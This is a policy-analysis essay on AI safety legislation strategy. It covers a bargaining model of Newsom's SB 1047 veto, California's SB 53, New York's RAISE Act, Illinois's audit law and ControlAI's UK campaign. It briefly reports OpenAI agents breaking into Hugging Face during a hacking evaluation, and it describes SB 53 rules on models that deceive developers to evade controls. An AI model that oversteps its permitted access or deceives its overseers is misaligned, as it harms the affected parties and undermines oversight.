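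Newsom's remark about false security is the ceiling argument, which usually comes from people who want a ban. He used it to reject a fairly moderate bill, which left California without a frontier AI safety law for a year.

### A bargaining model with one round

Thomas Romer and Howard Rosenthal published the standard model of this kind of bargaining in 1978. One side makes a take-it-or-leave-it proposal, and the other either accepts it or keeps the status quo. Romer and Rosenthal were thinking of officials who put spending proposals to voters, but a legislature that sends a bill to a governor is in much the same position if it can't override a veto.

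In this illustration, the strictness of AI law runs from 0 (no law) to 100 (a permanent ban). Suppose the governor's ideal law is at 20, and he judges every other law by its distance from 20. Having no law is 20 points from his ideal. A law at 40 is also 20 points away, so he will just barely sign it, and he will sign anything milder. A law at 45 is 25 points away, which he likes less than having no law, so he vetoes it.

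Suppose the sponsors want a law at 90. If they send the governor a bill at 90, he vetoes it and they get 0. If they send him a bill at 20, he signs it, but they get only half of what he would have accepted. Their best bill is 40, the strictest he will sign, which is always twice his ideal minus the position of the status quo (here 2 × 20 − 0). How much the sponsors want and what they asked for earlier don't matter, because he only compares the bill on his desk with having no law.

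In this model, advocates who ask only for what the governor already wants are asking for too little, and those who insist on more than 40 get nothing. Demanding 90 first can help only if it changes how the governor judges the options. It might persuade him that the danger is greater than he thought, which moves his ideal. It might make having no law look worse to him. Or it might make 40 feel like a concession he ought to reward, a psychological effect that the basic model leaves out. But it could also convince him that the sponsors are fanatics.

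| Effect of first demanding 90 | What changes | Strictest law he signs |
|---|---|---|
| None | Nothing | 40 |
| He takes the danger more seriously | His ideal rises from 20 to 25 | 50 |
| He becomes more afraid of doing nothing | No law now seems as bad as a law at −10 would have | 50 |
| He gives credit for the concession | He accepts a law 25 points from his ideal, up from 20 | 45 |
| He distrusts the whole cause | His ideal falls from 20 to 15 | 30 |

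Moving his ideal by one point moves the limit by two, so persuasion has twice the effect, point for point, of making the status quo look worse. A loss of trust has an equally large effect in the opposite direction.

Real sponsors don't know the governor's limit. Transformer reported that Newsom dodged questions about SB 1047 in the spring, and in August his spokesman told the Los Angeles Times only that he would evaluate it "on its merits". Suppose that his ideal is equally likely to be 10, 20 or 30, so that the strictest law he will sign is at 20, 40 or 60. A bill at 20 always becomes law, which gives the sponsors 20 points. A bill at 40 becomes law two times out of three and averages about 27 points, while a bill at 60 becomes law one time in three and averages 20. The sponsors do best with a bill at 40 even though he will veto it a third of the time, so one veto is poor evidence that they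 asked for too much.

The best bill also depends on how much a mild law achieves. If laws below 50 do almost nothing to prevent a catastrophe, the sponsors should send a bill at 60 and accept that it will probably fail. Akash traced his argument with Levin to the same disagreement about how much mild laws help.

The model's weakest assumption is that a single number can measure strictness. Newsom said he objected to the kind of rule as well as its severity, so he might have preferred a bill that regulated small but dangerous models, even if it was stricter on paper. The model also leaves out lobbying, except as one influence on the governor's ideal level of strictness.

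### What opening high gained

People who advise sponsors to start with strong demands usually appeal to anchoring. They argue that a strict first draft makes the amended one look mild, so the governor signs a version he would have rejected if the sponsors had started with it.

In the case of SB 1047, only Anthropic's response supports the idea of anchoring. The company rejected the July text, got half of what it wanted and then leaned towards the bill. If Wiener had introduced the August text in February, Anthropic might have treated it as a starting point and asked for further cuts. But the company is a poor test of anchoring, because the bill had moved towards its position and it had already acknowledged in July that the bill's central aims were worthy.

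Newsom gave no sign of having been anchored by the first draft. In his veto message, he didn't mention any of the amendments and described the final text as imposing "stringent standards". A governor would naturally compare the bill with having no law, or with what companies were already doing voluntarily. He was not negotiating with Wiener in February and had no reason to treat the first draft as an opening offer.

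Advocates who open with a strong demand may find that people keep opposing it after it has been softened, as may have happened with SB 1047. When Anthropic endorsed SB 53 in 2025, it contrasted that bill with the "prescriptive technical mandates that plagued last year's efforts". That phrase describes the amended August 2024 text of SB 1047 less well than the February text, under which a state division would have written standards. In an August 2024 letter, Anthropic had welcomed a rule that left the details of each protocol to the company.

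A bill also differs from a price in that each extra demand can create a new opponent, while asking too much for a car annoys only one buyer. The February text worried open-source developers with its shutdown rules, cloud companies with its pricing rules, and startups with its size threshold. Anthropic told the legislature in July that most of the opposition came from provisions that had little or nothing to do with preventing catastrophe. In August it told Newsom that the bill's supporters had underrated this problem "until very late in the process". As a company, Anthropic had an interest in saying so, but the pricing rules are a good example. The sponsors lost nothing important by dropping them, and doing so won nobody over.

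Wiener doesn't seem to have deliberately asked for more than he wanted. He called the bill light-touch from the spring onwards, and Fortune (2024) quoted him saying so again just before the Assembly vote. The case is therefore better evidence about making concessions under pressure than about opening with an inflated demand. Nobody put a pause bill before the same legislature, so we also can't tell whether SB 1047 would have looked more moderate next to one.

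### What moderation gained

The response to SB 1047 is some evidence against the view that modest requests earn credibility. The bill banned nothing, but its sponsors still came under attack. On 2 August, Andreessen Horowitz (2024) told Wiener that the bill would hinder innovation and investment, weaken America's lead in technology and put arbitrary obstacles in the way of a competitive industry. An opponent of a pause could have used most of the same words. In April, Akash had warned that opponents of regulation would call any of it radical.

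Maximalists can reasonably conclude that there was little to lose by asking for more. But attacks on a bill matter only if they convince somebody with a vote. Large majorities in both houses voted for the bill after months of hearing that it would destroy California's AI industry, and it is hard to imagine 48 Assembly members voting for a moratorium in 2024. A LessWrong commenter defended the moderate approach by arguing that opponents may lie about a modest bill and win anyway, but that a request for basic reporting is much harder to argue against.

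The veto message also suggests that Newsom took the sponsors seriously, since he disputed the bill's design but agreed with its premise. According to Senator Scott Wiener's office, he then convened a group of experts to recommend a better approach, and Wiener turned their work into SB 53. Newsom would probably have treated the sponsors of a moratorium less kindly, though governors often soften a veto by promising to do something else, and he gave up nothing by making this promise in September 2024.

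### Two lessons from one veto

Advocates drew opposite conclusions. Some decided that if the industry would fight even SB 1047, it would fight any bill worth passing, so it made more sense to build a mass movement and argue openly for a pause. One of them said the companies negotiated to win concessions without giving any. This is unfair to Anthropic, which shifted its position after the amendments, but it fits the other groups in the table of concessions fairly well.

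Others, like the drafter who spoke to Soares, decided that the bill was too demanding, and the move to a disclosure law in 2025 followed that reading. The veto alone doesn't show which provision went too far. SB 53 left out SB 1047's annual audits, liability for catastrophes, shutdown duty and new board, and Newsom never had to decide on a bill that kept only some of these. Anthropic's version would have kept the liability and removed the agency. That would have tested whether he objected to the cost for companies or to a new bureaucracy.

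Newsom's signing of SB 53 shows that he was willing to accept an AI safety law, though perhaps only one that put little burden on the companies.

The main parties have mostly defended what they did. In *Governor Newsom Vetoes AI Safety Bill SB 1047, Disappointing Advocates* (2024), the sponsors called the veto a setback for responsible AI development around the world, but credited the bill with bringing AI safety to the forefront of a national movement. Newsom agreed that it had "magnified the conversation". CalChamber (2024), the business lobby that had opposed the bill throughout, thanked him and said that efforts to promote AI safety were critical, but warned that this bill would have stifled innovation. Anthropic criticized the bill more harshly in 2025 than in its letter of August 2024, perhaps because by 2025 it had a bill it liked better.

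Newsom's position has changed the most. The monitoring and emergency shutdown power he recommended in autumn 2026, after the Hugging Face break-in, went further than the bill he had vetoed. He was about to leave office, and most Californians had wanted compulsory safety testing even before the summer, so the break-in is not the only possible explanation. But the break-in made having no law look worse, which is what a strong opening demand has to do in the bargaining model.

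## Reporting and transparency rules since 2023: a first step or an upper limit

California already had a frontier AI law, SB 53, when Newsom recommended an emergency shutdown power in autumn 2026. SB 53 is one of several reporting rules that American governments have adopted since 2023. All of them are moderate demands that succeeded, so they can help show whether small laws lead to stronger ones or become the upper limit.

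### The federal rule of 2023

President Biden's executive order of October 2023 told the Commerce Department to collect reports from any company that was training, or planned to train, a model with more than 10²⁶ operations. For models trained mainly on biological sequence data, the threshold was 10²³. Companies did not need permission to train a model, but they had to describe their training runs, their protections against theft of model weights, and their red-teaming results. Owners of very large computing clusters had to report each cluster's location and computing power.

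The order relied on the Defense Production Act, a Korean War law that lets a president demand information from industry. The department began asking for reports in early 2024 and in September proposed a rule to make them quarterly, but it never finalized the rule. President Trump revoked the order on 20 January 2025, his first day back in office. Three days later he signed another that, according to the law firm Alston & Bird, told agencies to eliminate regulatory barriers to AI innovation.

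The reporting that Levin had hoped to see expanded stopped, but some related measures survived. The Defense Production Act is still law, so another president could issue the same demand. The institute that Commerce created to test models kept working under a new name. SB 1047, SB 53 and the New York and Illinois laws all use the order's figure of 10²⁶ operations. The legacy is small, but later drafters started with a threshold that the companies already knew.

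### What SB 53 requires

Encode and Economic Security California Action, two of the three groups that sponsored SB 1047, also sponsored SB 53, according to *SB 53* (2025), a California Legislature staff analysis. Steptoe's *California Is Instituting New Compliance Obligations Under the First AI Safety Act* notes that earlier proposals would also have required outside audits and a "kill switch" for some models.

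The enacted text in GovBuddy's *SB 53* (2025) puts most of the duties on large frontier developers, which are companies that had revenue above $500 million in the previous year and have trained, or started to train, a model using more than 10²⁶ operations. Each must publish and follow a "frontier AI framework", which is essentially a scaling policy. The framework must describe how the company decides that a model has dangerous capabilities, which safeguards it then applies, how it protects unreleased weights and how it manages the risks of using its models internally.

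California's SB 53 does not set a minimum standard for safeguards. The state can enforce a company's scaling policy only as long as the company keeps it, and a company that weakens its policy only has to publish the new version, with a justification, within 30 days. The law had been in force for almost eight weeks when Anthropic removed its pledge to pause in February 2026, and it did not prevent the change.

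The attorney general can sue a large developer that breaks its framework, hides an incident or misleads the public about its compliance. The penalty is at most $1 million per violation, which is 0.2% of the annual revenue of the smallest company that counts as a large developer. Fines of that size will matter less to a large company than the embarrassment of a lawsuit.

Developers must also publish a report with each new model. The largest must send the state's Office of Emergency Services a summary of their assessments of catastrophic risk from internal use of their models, normally every three months. The law protects whistleblowers, but only employees whose job involves assessing or managing the risk of critical incidents. Other employees would have to rely on California's general whistleblower law.

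California's duty to report a "critical safety incident" within 15 days is narrow. Most of the definition requires a death, an injury or a catastrophe, which the law defines as more than 50 people killed or seriously hurt, or over $1 billion in damage. The rest covers a model that deceives its developer to get around controls, if this shows a materially greater risk of catastrophe and did not happen in a test designed to provoke it. In a notorious 2026 incident, OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face during a hacking evaluation, and nobody reported injuries. Whether the law obliged OpenAI to report the break-in therefore depends on how a court would read the deception provision.

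SB 53 asked for much less than SB 1047 but won hardly any more support in the legislature. Its final Senate vote was 29 to 8, according to LegiScan's *CA SB53* (2025), compared with 30 to 9 for SB 1047 a year earlier. Governor Newsom, who had vetoed SB 1047, signed SB 53 and presented it as a blueprint for other states, according to the Future of Privacy Forum's *California's SB 53*.

### New York's bill before and after the governor

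In June 2025, three months before Newsom signed SB 53, New York's legislature passed a stronger bill, the *Responsible AI safety and education act* (New York State Senate, 2025), known as the RAISE Act. It would have forbidden a large developer to deploy a frontier model if doing so created an unreasonable risk of critical harm, meaning at least 100 deaths or serious injuries, or $1 billion in damage. Developers would have had to keep records of their safety tests detailed enough for outsiders to repeat the tests. Fines could have reached $10 million for a first violation and $30 million for later ones, and the attorney general could have asked a court to order compliance.

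Governor Kathy Hochul proposed a complete rewrite of the RAISE Act through chapter amendments, which are changes that New York legislators agree to pass the year after a governor signs a bill. Route Fifty's *Hochul signs watered down AI regs* (2025) reports that she treated the rewrite as her best offer, that legislators could not accept so much weakening, and that their leaders eventually won back some of what it had removed. Andrews, in *Hochul enacts New York's AI safety and transparency bill*, attributes the changes to pressure from the technology industry. Hochul signed the bill on 19 December 2025 and the amendments on 27 March 2026, according to *New York Finalizes RAISE Act for Frontier AI Models*.

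The New York State Senate's amended text, *An Act to amend the general business law* (2026), copies most of California's wording. It drops the ban on deploying dangerous models, the duty to keep test records detailed enough for the tests to be repeated, and the attorney general's power to seek court orders under the act. It also cuts the fines by 90%, to $1 million for a first violation and $3 million for later ones.

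The amendments also replaced New York's definition of an incident with California's. The original version covered a model "autonomously engaging in behavior other than at the request of a user", and any critical failure of technical controls, if either showed an increased risk of critical harm. That definition fits the Hugging Face break-in much better than California's does. The original act would have taken effect 90 days after signature, in March 2026, four months before the break-in. The amended act takes effect in January 2027. New York gave up a reporting rule that would probably have applied to the break-in, although Hochul might not have signed the original act.

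In return, legislators kept several important provisions of the original bill, according to MultiState's *New York Finalizes AI Safety Law After Last-Minute Negotiations (RAISE Act)*. Companies must report incidents within 72 hours, not 15 days. The act creates an office in the state's Department of Financial Services and makes the developers pay for it. Large developers may not develop or operate a frontier model in New York without filing a statement of who owns them and whom the state can contact. This requirement resembles a licence, but the act has no procedure for rejecting a company because its model is dangerous.

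The office may be the most important part. It can write regulations, including new reporting and publication requirements, without another vote by legislators. From 2028 it must publish an annual report that includes any changes to the law it recommends. However, it cannot use these powers to bring back the ban on deployment.

Hochul's rewrite also differs from the take-it-or-leave-it bargaining over SB 1047. A governor who can demand a rewrite can make her own offer, so the result will usually be closer to what she wanted.

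### Illinois requires audits and California invites them

Illinois's legislature passed SB 315 on 29 May 2026, and the governor signed it in early July. Davis Wright Tremaine's *Illinois Enacts Frontier AI Safety Law* (2026) counts it as the third state law built on the same template. The law combines California's framework and whistleblower protections with New York's registration, fees and 72-hour reporting deadline. Skadden's *Illinois Enacts AI Safety Law* (2026) contrasts that deadline with California's 15 days. LegiScan's *IL SB0315* (2026) classes the bill as broadly bipartisan, whereas only Democrats sponsored California's SB 53.

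The main addition in the Illinois law is an annual audit by an independent third party, starting in 2028. Latham & Watkins' *Illinois Joins Growing State-Level Effort to Regulate Frontier AI* (2026) calls it the first such requirement in the country. Under the Illinois General Assembly's *Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act*, the auditor and the developer may not have a financial interest in each other, and the fee may not depend on the result. The auditor sees unredacted documents and assesses the developer's internal controls. Within 30 days of receiving the report, the developer must publish a summary and a redacted copy.

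Under the Illinois law, the developer still chooses and pays the auditor, and it can restrict note-taking and make the auditor read documents on its premises. The auditor checks whether the company has followed the law, which largely means following its own framework, so an auditor could truthfully approve a company that kept its promises but had promised very little. The law avoids Westover's objection to safety cases because it doesn't ask auditors to certify that a model is safe. Cooley (2026) describes the law as a move from documenting safety processes to demonstrating that they work as intended, which is fair if "as intended" means as the company intended.

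California then took a milder step on 9 September 2026, when Newsom signed SB 813 and AB 1405. According to CIO Dive, SB 813 sets out how outside organisations can assess AI systems, and AB 1405 creates a state register of AI auditors with standards for their independence. *SB 813* (2026), a July analysis by the California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection, said that California had not yet enacted any requirement for independent audits. *Newsom Signs McNerney's Landmark Bill to Assess Artificial Intelligence Safety Risks*, from Sen. Jerry McNerney's office, calls the SB 813 framework voluntary, so the framework does not add such a requirement.

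The July version of SB 813 would have created a seven-member commission to write two sets of standards, one for obeying existing law and one for going well beyond it. Technology trade associations opposed the bill even though a company could not have been held liable merely for failing to meet the standards. The signed version puts the Government Operations Agency in charge of the framework.

McNerney's office called SB 813 the first law of its kind in the nation, but Virginia's governor had approved a bill on independent verification organisations in April (FastDemocracy, *Artificial intelligence; framework for person/entity acting as an independent verification org*, 2026).

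| Rule | Main duties for developers | Deadline for incident reports | Outside audits | Largest fine |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Federal order, October 2023 (revoked January 2025) | Report large training runs, security measures and test results | None | None | None in the order |
| California SB 53, September 2025 | Publish and follow a framework, and report on each new model | 15 days | Not required | $1 million |
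| New York RAISE Act, as passed in June 2025 | Publish a safety protocol, and do not deploy a model that poses an unreasonable risk | 72 hours | Not required | $10 million, then $30 million |
| New York RAISE Act, as amended in March 2026 | As in California, plus registration and fees, but without whistleblower rules | 72 hours | Not required | $1 million, then $3 million |
| Illinois SB 315, July 2026 | As in California, plus registration and fees | 72 hours | Every year from 2028 | $1 million, then $3 million |
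| California SB 813 and AB 1405, September 2026 | None, as the laws set rules for auditors | Not applicable | Voluntary | Not applicable |

### Federal attempts to override the states in 2025

Congress can override a state law even if the law survives a change of governor. In May 2025 the House of Representatives passed a budget bill that would have stopped states from enforcing most AI laws for ten years. No state had a frontier safety law at the time. The moratorium's supporters complained about the hundreds of AI bills of every kind in state legislatures.

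In the Senate, Cruz tied the moratorium to federal broadband money so that it could stay in the budget bill, which a filibuster could not block. He and Marsha Blackburn, a Republican from Tennessee, agreed to shorten it to five years, but she withdrew from the deal. On 1 July the Senate voted 99 to 1 to strike the moratorium from the bill.

The Senate vote to remove the moratorium on state AI laws makes the AI safety movement look more influential than it was. The moratorium had also angered governors, child safety groups and musicians who wanted protection from voice cloning, and Cruz himself voted to remove it after his deal collapsed. The vote does show that a ban on state laws with no federal rules to replace them had very little support. A later attempt to attach preemption to the annual defence bill also failed.

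Trump then acted alone, issuing an executive order on 11 December that directed agencies to challenge state laws that got in the way of a "minimally burdensome national standard", according to Davis Wright Tremaine's *New York Enacts RAISE Act for AI Transparency Amid Federal Preemption Debate* (2025). An executive order can't repeal a state law, so the administration would have to win in court or persuade Congress. The order's main example of a bad law was Colorado's, which concerns algorithmic discrimination, not catastrophic risk. Hochul signed the RAISE Act eight days after the order.

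All three new state laws also let a developer meet the incident-reporting duty by obeying an equivalent or stricter federal standard, though Illinois accepts one only if it also requires independent audits. These clauses stop a weak federal rule from replacing the state ones, but Congress could still override the state laws. Anthropic's draft federal bill of 2026, for instance, uses language from California's laws and would override some state laws on the same subjects, according to Baker Botts' *Anthropic Proposes Its Own AI Safety Bill* (2026).

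### A second round of bargaining

In the one-round model, the governor's limit was twice his ideal minus the position of the existing law. With an ideal of 20 and no existing law, the limit was 40. Suppose the sponsors can't get a bill at 40 through the legislature this year but can get a modest law at 15 and try again later.

If the governor's ideal stays at 20, the modest law makes the second round harder. He now compares any new bill with a law only 5 points from his ideal, so he will sign nothing stricter than 25 (2 × 20 − 15). The first law has lowered his limit by 15 points, the same as its own strictness. This is the simplest form of the ceiling argument, in which the governor is less eager for a new law because he likes the one he has, and no one needs to be fooled.

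But the first law may also change his ideal. If it raises his ideal to 35, his limit rises to 55 (2 × 35 − 15). The two effects cancel when his ideal rises by 7.5 points, half the strictness of the first law.

| After the first round | Governor's ideal | Strictest second law he signs |
|---|---|---|
| No law | 20 | 40 |
| Law at 15, and he feels the matter is settled | 17 | 19 |
| Law at 15, and his views don't change | 20 | 25 |
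| Law at 15, and he becomes somewhat more willing to regulate | 27.5 | 40 |
| Law at 15, and he becomes much more willing to regulate | 35 | 55 |

Even if his views never change, the modest law isn't clearly a mistake. The state has a law at 15 now and one at 25 later. If the sponsors had waited, the state would have had no law now and one at 40 later. The totals are the same, so someone who weighs both periods equally should be indifferent. Someone who expects the danger to come mainly in the second period should prefer to wait, provided the period before a strong law arrives isn't dangerous too.

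Maximalists have a better argument for waiting if they expect a frightening incident. Suppose the incident, not the modest law, moves the governor's ideal from 20 to 35. If there is no law when it happens, he will sign a bill as strict as 70. If there is already a law at 15, he will go only to 55, which is 15 points less at the time when maximalists could have won the most. But an incident may come when nobody has a strong bill ready, and politicians may lose interest before anyone writes one.

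A first law can also make a governor more willing to regulate without making him more afraid of AI. He may want a mild law because he doubts that the state could judge a model or enforce an order. If the first law creates an office with experienced staff, he has less reason for that doubt and may then want the stricter law he had considered unworkable. The important question about small laws is whether they change enough minds or build enough of this capacity to make up for the demand for regulation they satisfy.

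### Reading the sequence both ways

The best evidence that modest rules lead to stricter ones is that Illinois required audits less than ten months after California required disclosure. But Illinois had no frontier law of its own, so its governor was choosing between SB 315 and no law. California's law could have influenced him by example, but it couldn't have satisfied his state's demand for regulation, which is how a modest law is supposed to become an upper limit.

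The demand for audits in Illinois was also older than SB 53. The Illinois General Assembly's *Artificial Intelligence Safety and Security Protocol Act* (2025), a bill from that February, already proposed annual audits, and SB 1047 would have started them in California in 2026, two years before Illinois's audits begin. SB 53, California's disclosure law, can't have inspired the idea, but it provided definitions and duties that companies were already subject to. No audit bill had become law without that template, which probably made SB 315 look like an extension of existing rules, even to Republicans.

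Illinois legislators also had the option of treating disclosure as an upper limit. The Illinois General Assembly's *Artificial Intelligence Safety Act* (2026), introduced in February, would have protected developers from liability for critical harms they had not caused intentionally or recklessly, as long as they published a safety protocol and a transparency report. SB 315 contains no such protection and leaves duties under other laws in place.

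New York is the clearest example of a modest law acting as an upper limit, in this case on another state's law. Once California had a statute, Hochul could replace a stronger bill with one modelled on California's and still claim to be acting. California's law probably made New York's weaker, but it may also have saved it from a veto. The original RAISE Act resembled SB 1047, which Newsom vetoed when no milder alternative was available.

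Only California has reached a second round. It first added a voluntary framework, which is about what the model predicts for a governor whose views haven't changed. Newsom recommended a shutdown power that autumn, which suggests that his views had changed a great deal. The break-in is more likely to have changed them than SB 53, which may not have required OpenAI to report the break-in. MLex's *California enacts AI bills setting new standards for third-party audits* (2026) quotes his statement on signing the two audit bills, which referred to the "scale and potential consequences" of the technology.

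Anthropic's views moved in the same direction. According to the Assembly committee's July analysis, in 2024 the company wanted outside testing to develop gradually, through experiments by industry, government and academics. When Amodei asked for regulation to go "beyond transparency" in June 2026, he said this was because the risks had become real, not because disclosure laws had worked well.

Most of the evidence about capacity is still to come. California's first public summary of incident reports is due on 1 January 2027, New York's in 2028 and Illinois's in 2029. Until then, the public will see little of what these laws produce, because all three exempt the incident reports from public records requests. State officials can read the reports, share them with other parts of government and learn from them, but voters can't see whether they contain anything alarming.

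### What research on policy feedback has found

Political scientists call the effect of a law on later politics policy feedback, and they have found that it can strengthen or weaken support for the law. Andrea Campbell's *How Policies Make Citizens* (2003) showed how Social Security helped turn older Americans into some of the country's most active voters. The pension gave them money and time for politics, and a benefit to defend. Eric Patashnik's *Reforms at Risk* (2008) examined what happened to American reforms after they passed. Airline deregulation lasted partly because Congress abolished the agency that had controlled fares and the airlines rebuilt their businesses around the new system. The tax reform of 1986 had few organised defenders, and Congress gradually put back many of the special breaks it had removed.

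Biden's reporting rule had hardly any defenders with a stake in keeping it. State disclosure laws may have a few more. Audit firms will earn fees in Illinois, which gives them a reason to want other states to copy its audit requirement. New York's office will have its own staff and receive money from developers. Companies that have already paid to comply may want their competitors to have to pay too. These groups are still far smaller than the millions of pensioners, and some of their members will want the rules to stay as they are rather than become stricter.

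Michael Pahle and colleagues (2018) studied how climate policy in Germany and California became stricter over time. They argued that early measures, such as support for renewable energy, made later ones easier by cutting the cost of clean technology and creating businesses that gained from it. Disclosure doesn't make a pause less costly or create businesses that would gain from one. It could make testing cheaper and better, so by analogy it seems more likely to lead to strict testing than to a ban.

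Experiments on climate policy support the ceiling argument. David Hagmann, Emily Ho and George Loewenstein (2019) ran six experiments, one with people involved in policymaking, and found that participants were less likely to support a carbon tax when the choices also included a nudge that enrolled households in green energy by default. They thought the nudge gave people false hope of solving the problem cheaply. Neil Malhotra, Benoît Monin and Michael Tomz (2019) found that modest voluntary programmes by companies reduced demand for strict environmental regulation among voters, activists and government officials. The effect was strongest when the whole industry took part, which makes the study relevant to scaling policies and to the accord that Trump signed with six technology companies.

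These experiments measured what people said shortly after reading about a policy, so they don't show what people think after living with one for years. The effect could also be smaller for AI policy, because a carbon tax visibly costs households money and gives them a reason to welcome an excuse for avoiding it, while most voters wouldn't expect to pay for an AI audit.

Hagmann and colleagues also found that the nudge no longer reduced support for the tax when they told participants how little the nudge would achieve and played down the cost of the tax. Participants still liked the nudge. If AI laws work the same way, sponsors who admit how little a disclosure law does could pass it without weakening support for stricter rules. Politicians rarely describe their own laws that way. McNerney's office, for example, announced SB 813, a voluntary framework, as a "landmark law" that would help ensure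 AI "remains safe and beneficial".

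## ControlAI's campaign in the UK Parliament

From late 2024, ControlAI's staff told British politicians that superintelligence could wipe out humanity, and asked them to support regulation that the Labour Party had already promised. Once the group had built up support, it asked for a ban. By contrast, the people who drafted California's SB 1047 avoided talk of extinction and asked for a fairly demanding law.

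### An alarming statement and a modest request

ControlAI asked each politician to sign a short statement. It began by noting that Nobel laureates, AI scientists and company chief executives had called reducing the risk of extinction from AI a global priority, then claimed that superintelligent systems "would compromise national and global security". Its only request was for Britain to deliver "on its promise to introduce binding regulation on the most powerful AI systems".

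Labour had made that promise in its manifesto, which Labour MP Alex Sobel quotes in *AI superintelligence regulation is what we owe voters of this generation* (LabourList, 2025). Labour MPs who signed were therefore asking the government to keep its word. The statement sounded extreme but committed signatories to very little, since they only had to repeat accurately what others had said about extinction, not predict it themselves.

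Even so, the first staffers and MPs who saw the statement expected it to fail. In *What We Learned from Briefing 140+ Lawmakers on the Threat from AI*, Leticia García Martínez recalls them saying, "Nobody will add their name to a statement with the word extinction in it." At times she believed them, but more than 100 politicians had signed by February 2026. She says she will change a minor point after a little criticism, but a core message only after a great deal. This rule worked here, but it would also keep a campaigner using a message that really was failing.

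García Martínez gave 140 introductory briefings for ControlAI between September 2024 and February 2026. In 126 of them she spoke to a politician directly, and in 14 only to staff. MPs made up 42% of the sample, members of the House of Lords 35%, and members of the Scottish, Welsh and Northern Irish legislatures 22%. A background in computing or an interest in environmental problems affected politicians' reactions more than party did, although she had expected Conservative and Labour politicians to react differently. One politician stopped her halfway through and asked, "Alright, but what can I do about it?" After that she brought up practical next steps earlier, which fits Akash's finding that policymakers dislike meetings in which advocates have no concrete request.

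The first ten or so signatures were the hardest to get, because early supporters couldn't point to colleagues who had already signed. The total then grew steadily as the briefings continued, and faster after 40 to 50 politicians had signed, since supporters introduced their colleagues and more constituents wrote to their MPs using ControlAI's email tool. García Martínez also credits outside causes, such as sexualised deepfakes, which made harm from AI easier to picture.

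This acceleration does not appear to have lasted, judging by the published totals. The campaign passed 100 supporters in December 2025, about a year after it began in earnest, and had 125 on 5 May 2026. It gained roughly eight supporters a month in the first year and five a month afterwards. By then ControlAI was expanding abroad and asking its British supporters for more than a signature, so its staff may have spent less time recruiting.

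### How fast was it?

The most detailed assessment of the campaign is an EA Forum post in which a user called lgonza and a co-author compare it with eight other British campaigns. They conclude that ControlAI's outreach to lawmakers deserves more funding. Both belong to Torchbearer Community, a group that some ControlAI staff founded and that works with ControlAI. They disclose this, and that ControlAI commented on their draft.

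Of the 125 signatories in May, 93 sat at Westminster and 32 in the devolved legislatures, whose members have no vote on Westminster bills. About three full-time staff had run the campaign, starting with no parliamentary contacts. Roughly 48.5% of the politicians who met ControlAI without already supporting it went on to sign. ControlAI had held a little over 160 meetings, which would account for about 80 signatures at that rate. The rest presumably came by email or through colleagues.

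lgonza ranks ControlAI at or near the top for speed, but the ranking counts peers and devolved politicians. Only MPs can pass a bill through the Commons, and counting them alone gives a less flattering result. The table uses lgonza's figures and treats ControlAI's Westminster supporters as half MPs and half peers, which is approximately right.

| Campaign | What MPs did | MPs | Months | MPs per month |
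|---|---|---|---|---|
| Friends of the Earth's Big Ask (2005) | Signed a parliamentary motion for a climate law | 412 | 42 | 9.8 |
| People's Pledge (2011) | Backed a referendum on EU membership | 87 | 12 | 7.3 |
| ControlAI (2024) | Signed the statement on AI | About 47 | 16 | 2.9 |
| Zero Hour (2020) | Backed a climate and nature bill | 192 | 66 | 2.9 |
| Net Zero Scrutiny Group (2022) | Signed letters against net zero policies | About 50 | 36 | 1.4 |

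The other four campaigns recruited councillors or voters, or built up loose memberships over decades, so their numbers aren't comparable.

lgonza has a good reply, which is that the faster campaigns had a head start. Polls already showed 61% support for an EU referendum when the People's Pledge began, and most people in British politics accepted climate change by 2005. Before ControlAI started, only one sitting legislator anywhere, the US congressman Ted Lieu, had signed a statement on extinction from AI. Recruiting some 47 MPs to an unfamiliar cause with three staff is impressive, but it is also only 7% of the House of Commons.

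Signing a statement also does not change the law. Eighteen months after the Big Ask began, the government included a climate bill in its legislative programme, and Parliament passed it in 2008. In July 2026, when ControlAI's campaign was slightly more than eighteen months old, Westminster Brief's *Artificial Intelligence* (2026) recorded a minister's answer to a question in the Lords about AI legislation. The minister offered a "regulation for growth Bill" and praised the AI Security Institute, the government body that tests advanced models.

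### From regulation to prohibition

García Martínez writes that as politicians came to understand the issue, ControlAI could make the case for prohibition more directly. Sobel, who had just signed the international call to prohibit superintelligence, made that case publicly in his December 2025 article. He used Labour's moderate promise of an AI bill to justify a maximal demand, arguing that the bill should make pursuing superintelligence illegal.

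In the same month, the AI minister, Kanishka Narayan, replied to a written question about superintelligence. According to Parallel Parliament's *Artificial Intelligence* (2025), he accepted that the possibility "must be taken seriously" and gave the AI Security Institute the job of building up evidence.

The House of Lords debated the subject twice in January 2026. On 8 January the Conservative peer Lord Fairfax of Cameron thanked ControlAI for its help with his speech, according to the transcript republished by Parallel Parliament (2026). He asked ministers to recognise superintelligence as an extinction threat, prevent its development in Britain and champion an international ban. Lord Leong, replying for the government, said most AI should be regulated where people use it, and doubted that a single AI bill could cover everything.

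Three weeks later Lord Hunt of Kings Heath, a Labour peer who also thanked ControlAI, asked the government about plans for an international moratorium. Ten peers spoke before the minister, and they divided about evenly (Parallel Parliament, 2026). Lady Neville-Jones, a Conservative, thought a moratorium highly desirable but impossible while Donald Trump was president. Lord Tarassenko, an independent peer, called it unenforceable. Lord Markham, another Conservative, argued that superintelligence would be easier to hide than nuclear weapons, and that a one-sided moratorium would help North Korea or al-Qaeda develop it first. Hunt had asked for an international agreement, so the objection to a one-sided moratorium did not apply to his proposal, though the worry about cheating did.

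None of the doubters laughed at the idea, unlike reporters at the White House in 2023, and some proposed moderate demands instead. Tarassenko wanted the government to consult on compelling companies to open their models to the AI Security Institute. Neville-Jones wanted companies to report what they were doing and submit to audits. An advocate of opening with a high demand would expect this, but the debate does not prove that either peer would have asked for less if Hunt had not asked for a moratorium.

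The minister, Lady Lloyd of Effra, repeated that existing regulators would handle most AI at the point of use, and declined to speculate about legislation. Hersey (2026), in *UK govt counters AI superintelligence moratorium call with strategic safety push*, reported this as a dismissal of the call for a superintelligence moratorium. On 3 February, Leong was a little more open, saying "We will legislate where necessary" but promising to do so carefully and without stifling innovation (Parallel Parliament, *AI Superintelligence Debate*, 2026).

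### The shutdown amendment

ControlAI's next demand was narrower. Sobel drafted an amendment to a government cyber security bill with ControlAI's help, and he and other MPs proposed it on 18 March 2026. It would have let a minister order the shutdown of a data centre or AI system in an emergency, meaning a reasonable likelihood of large-scale loss of life, serious damage to national security or major disruption to critical infrastructure.

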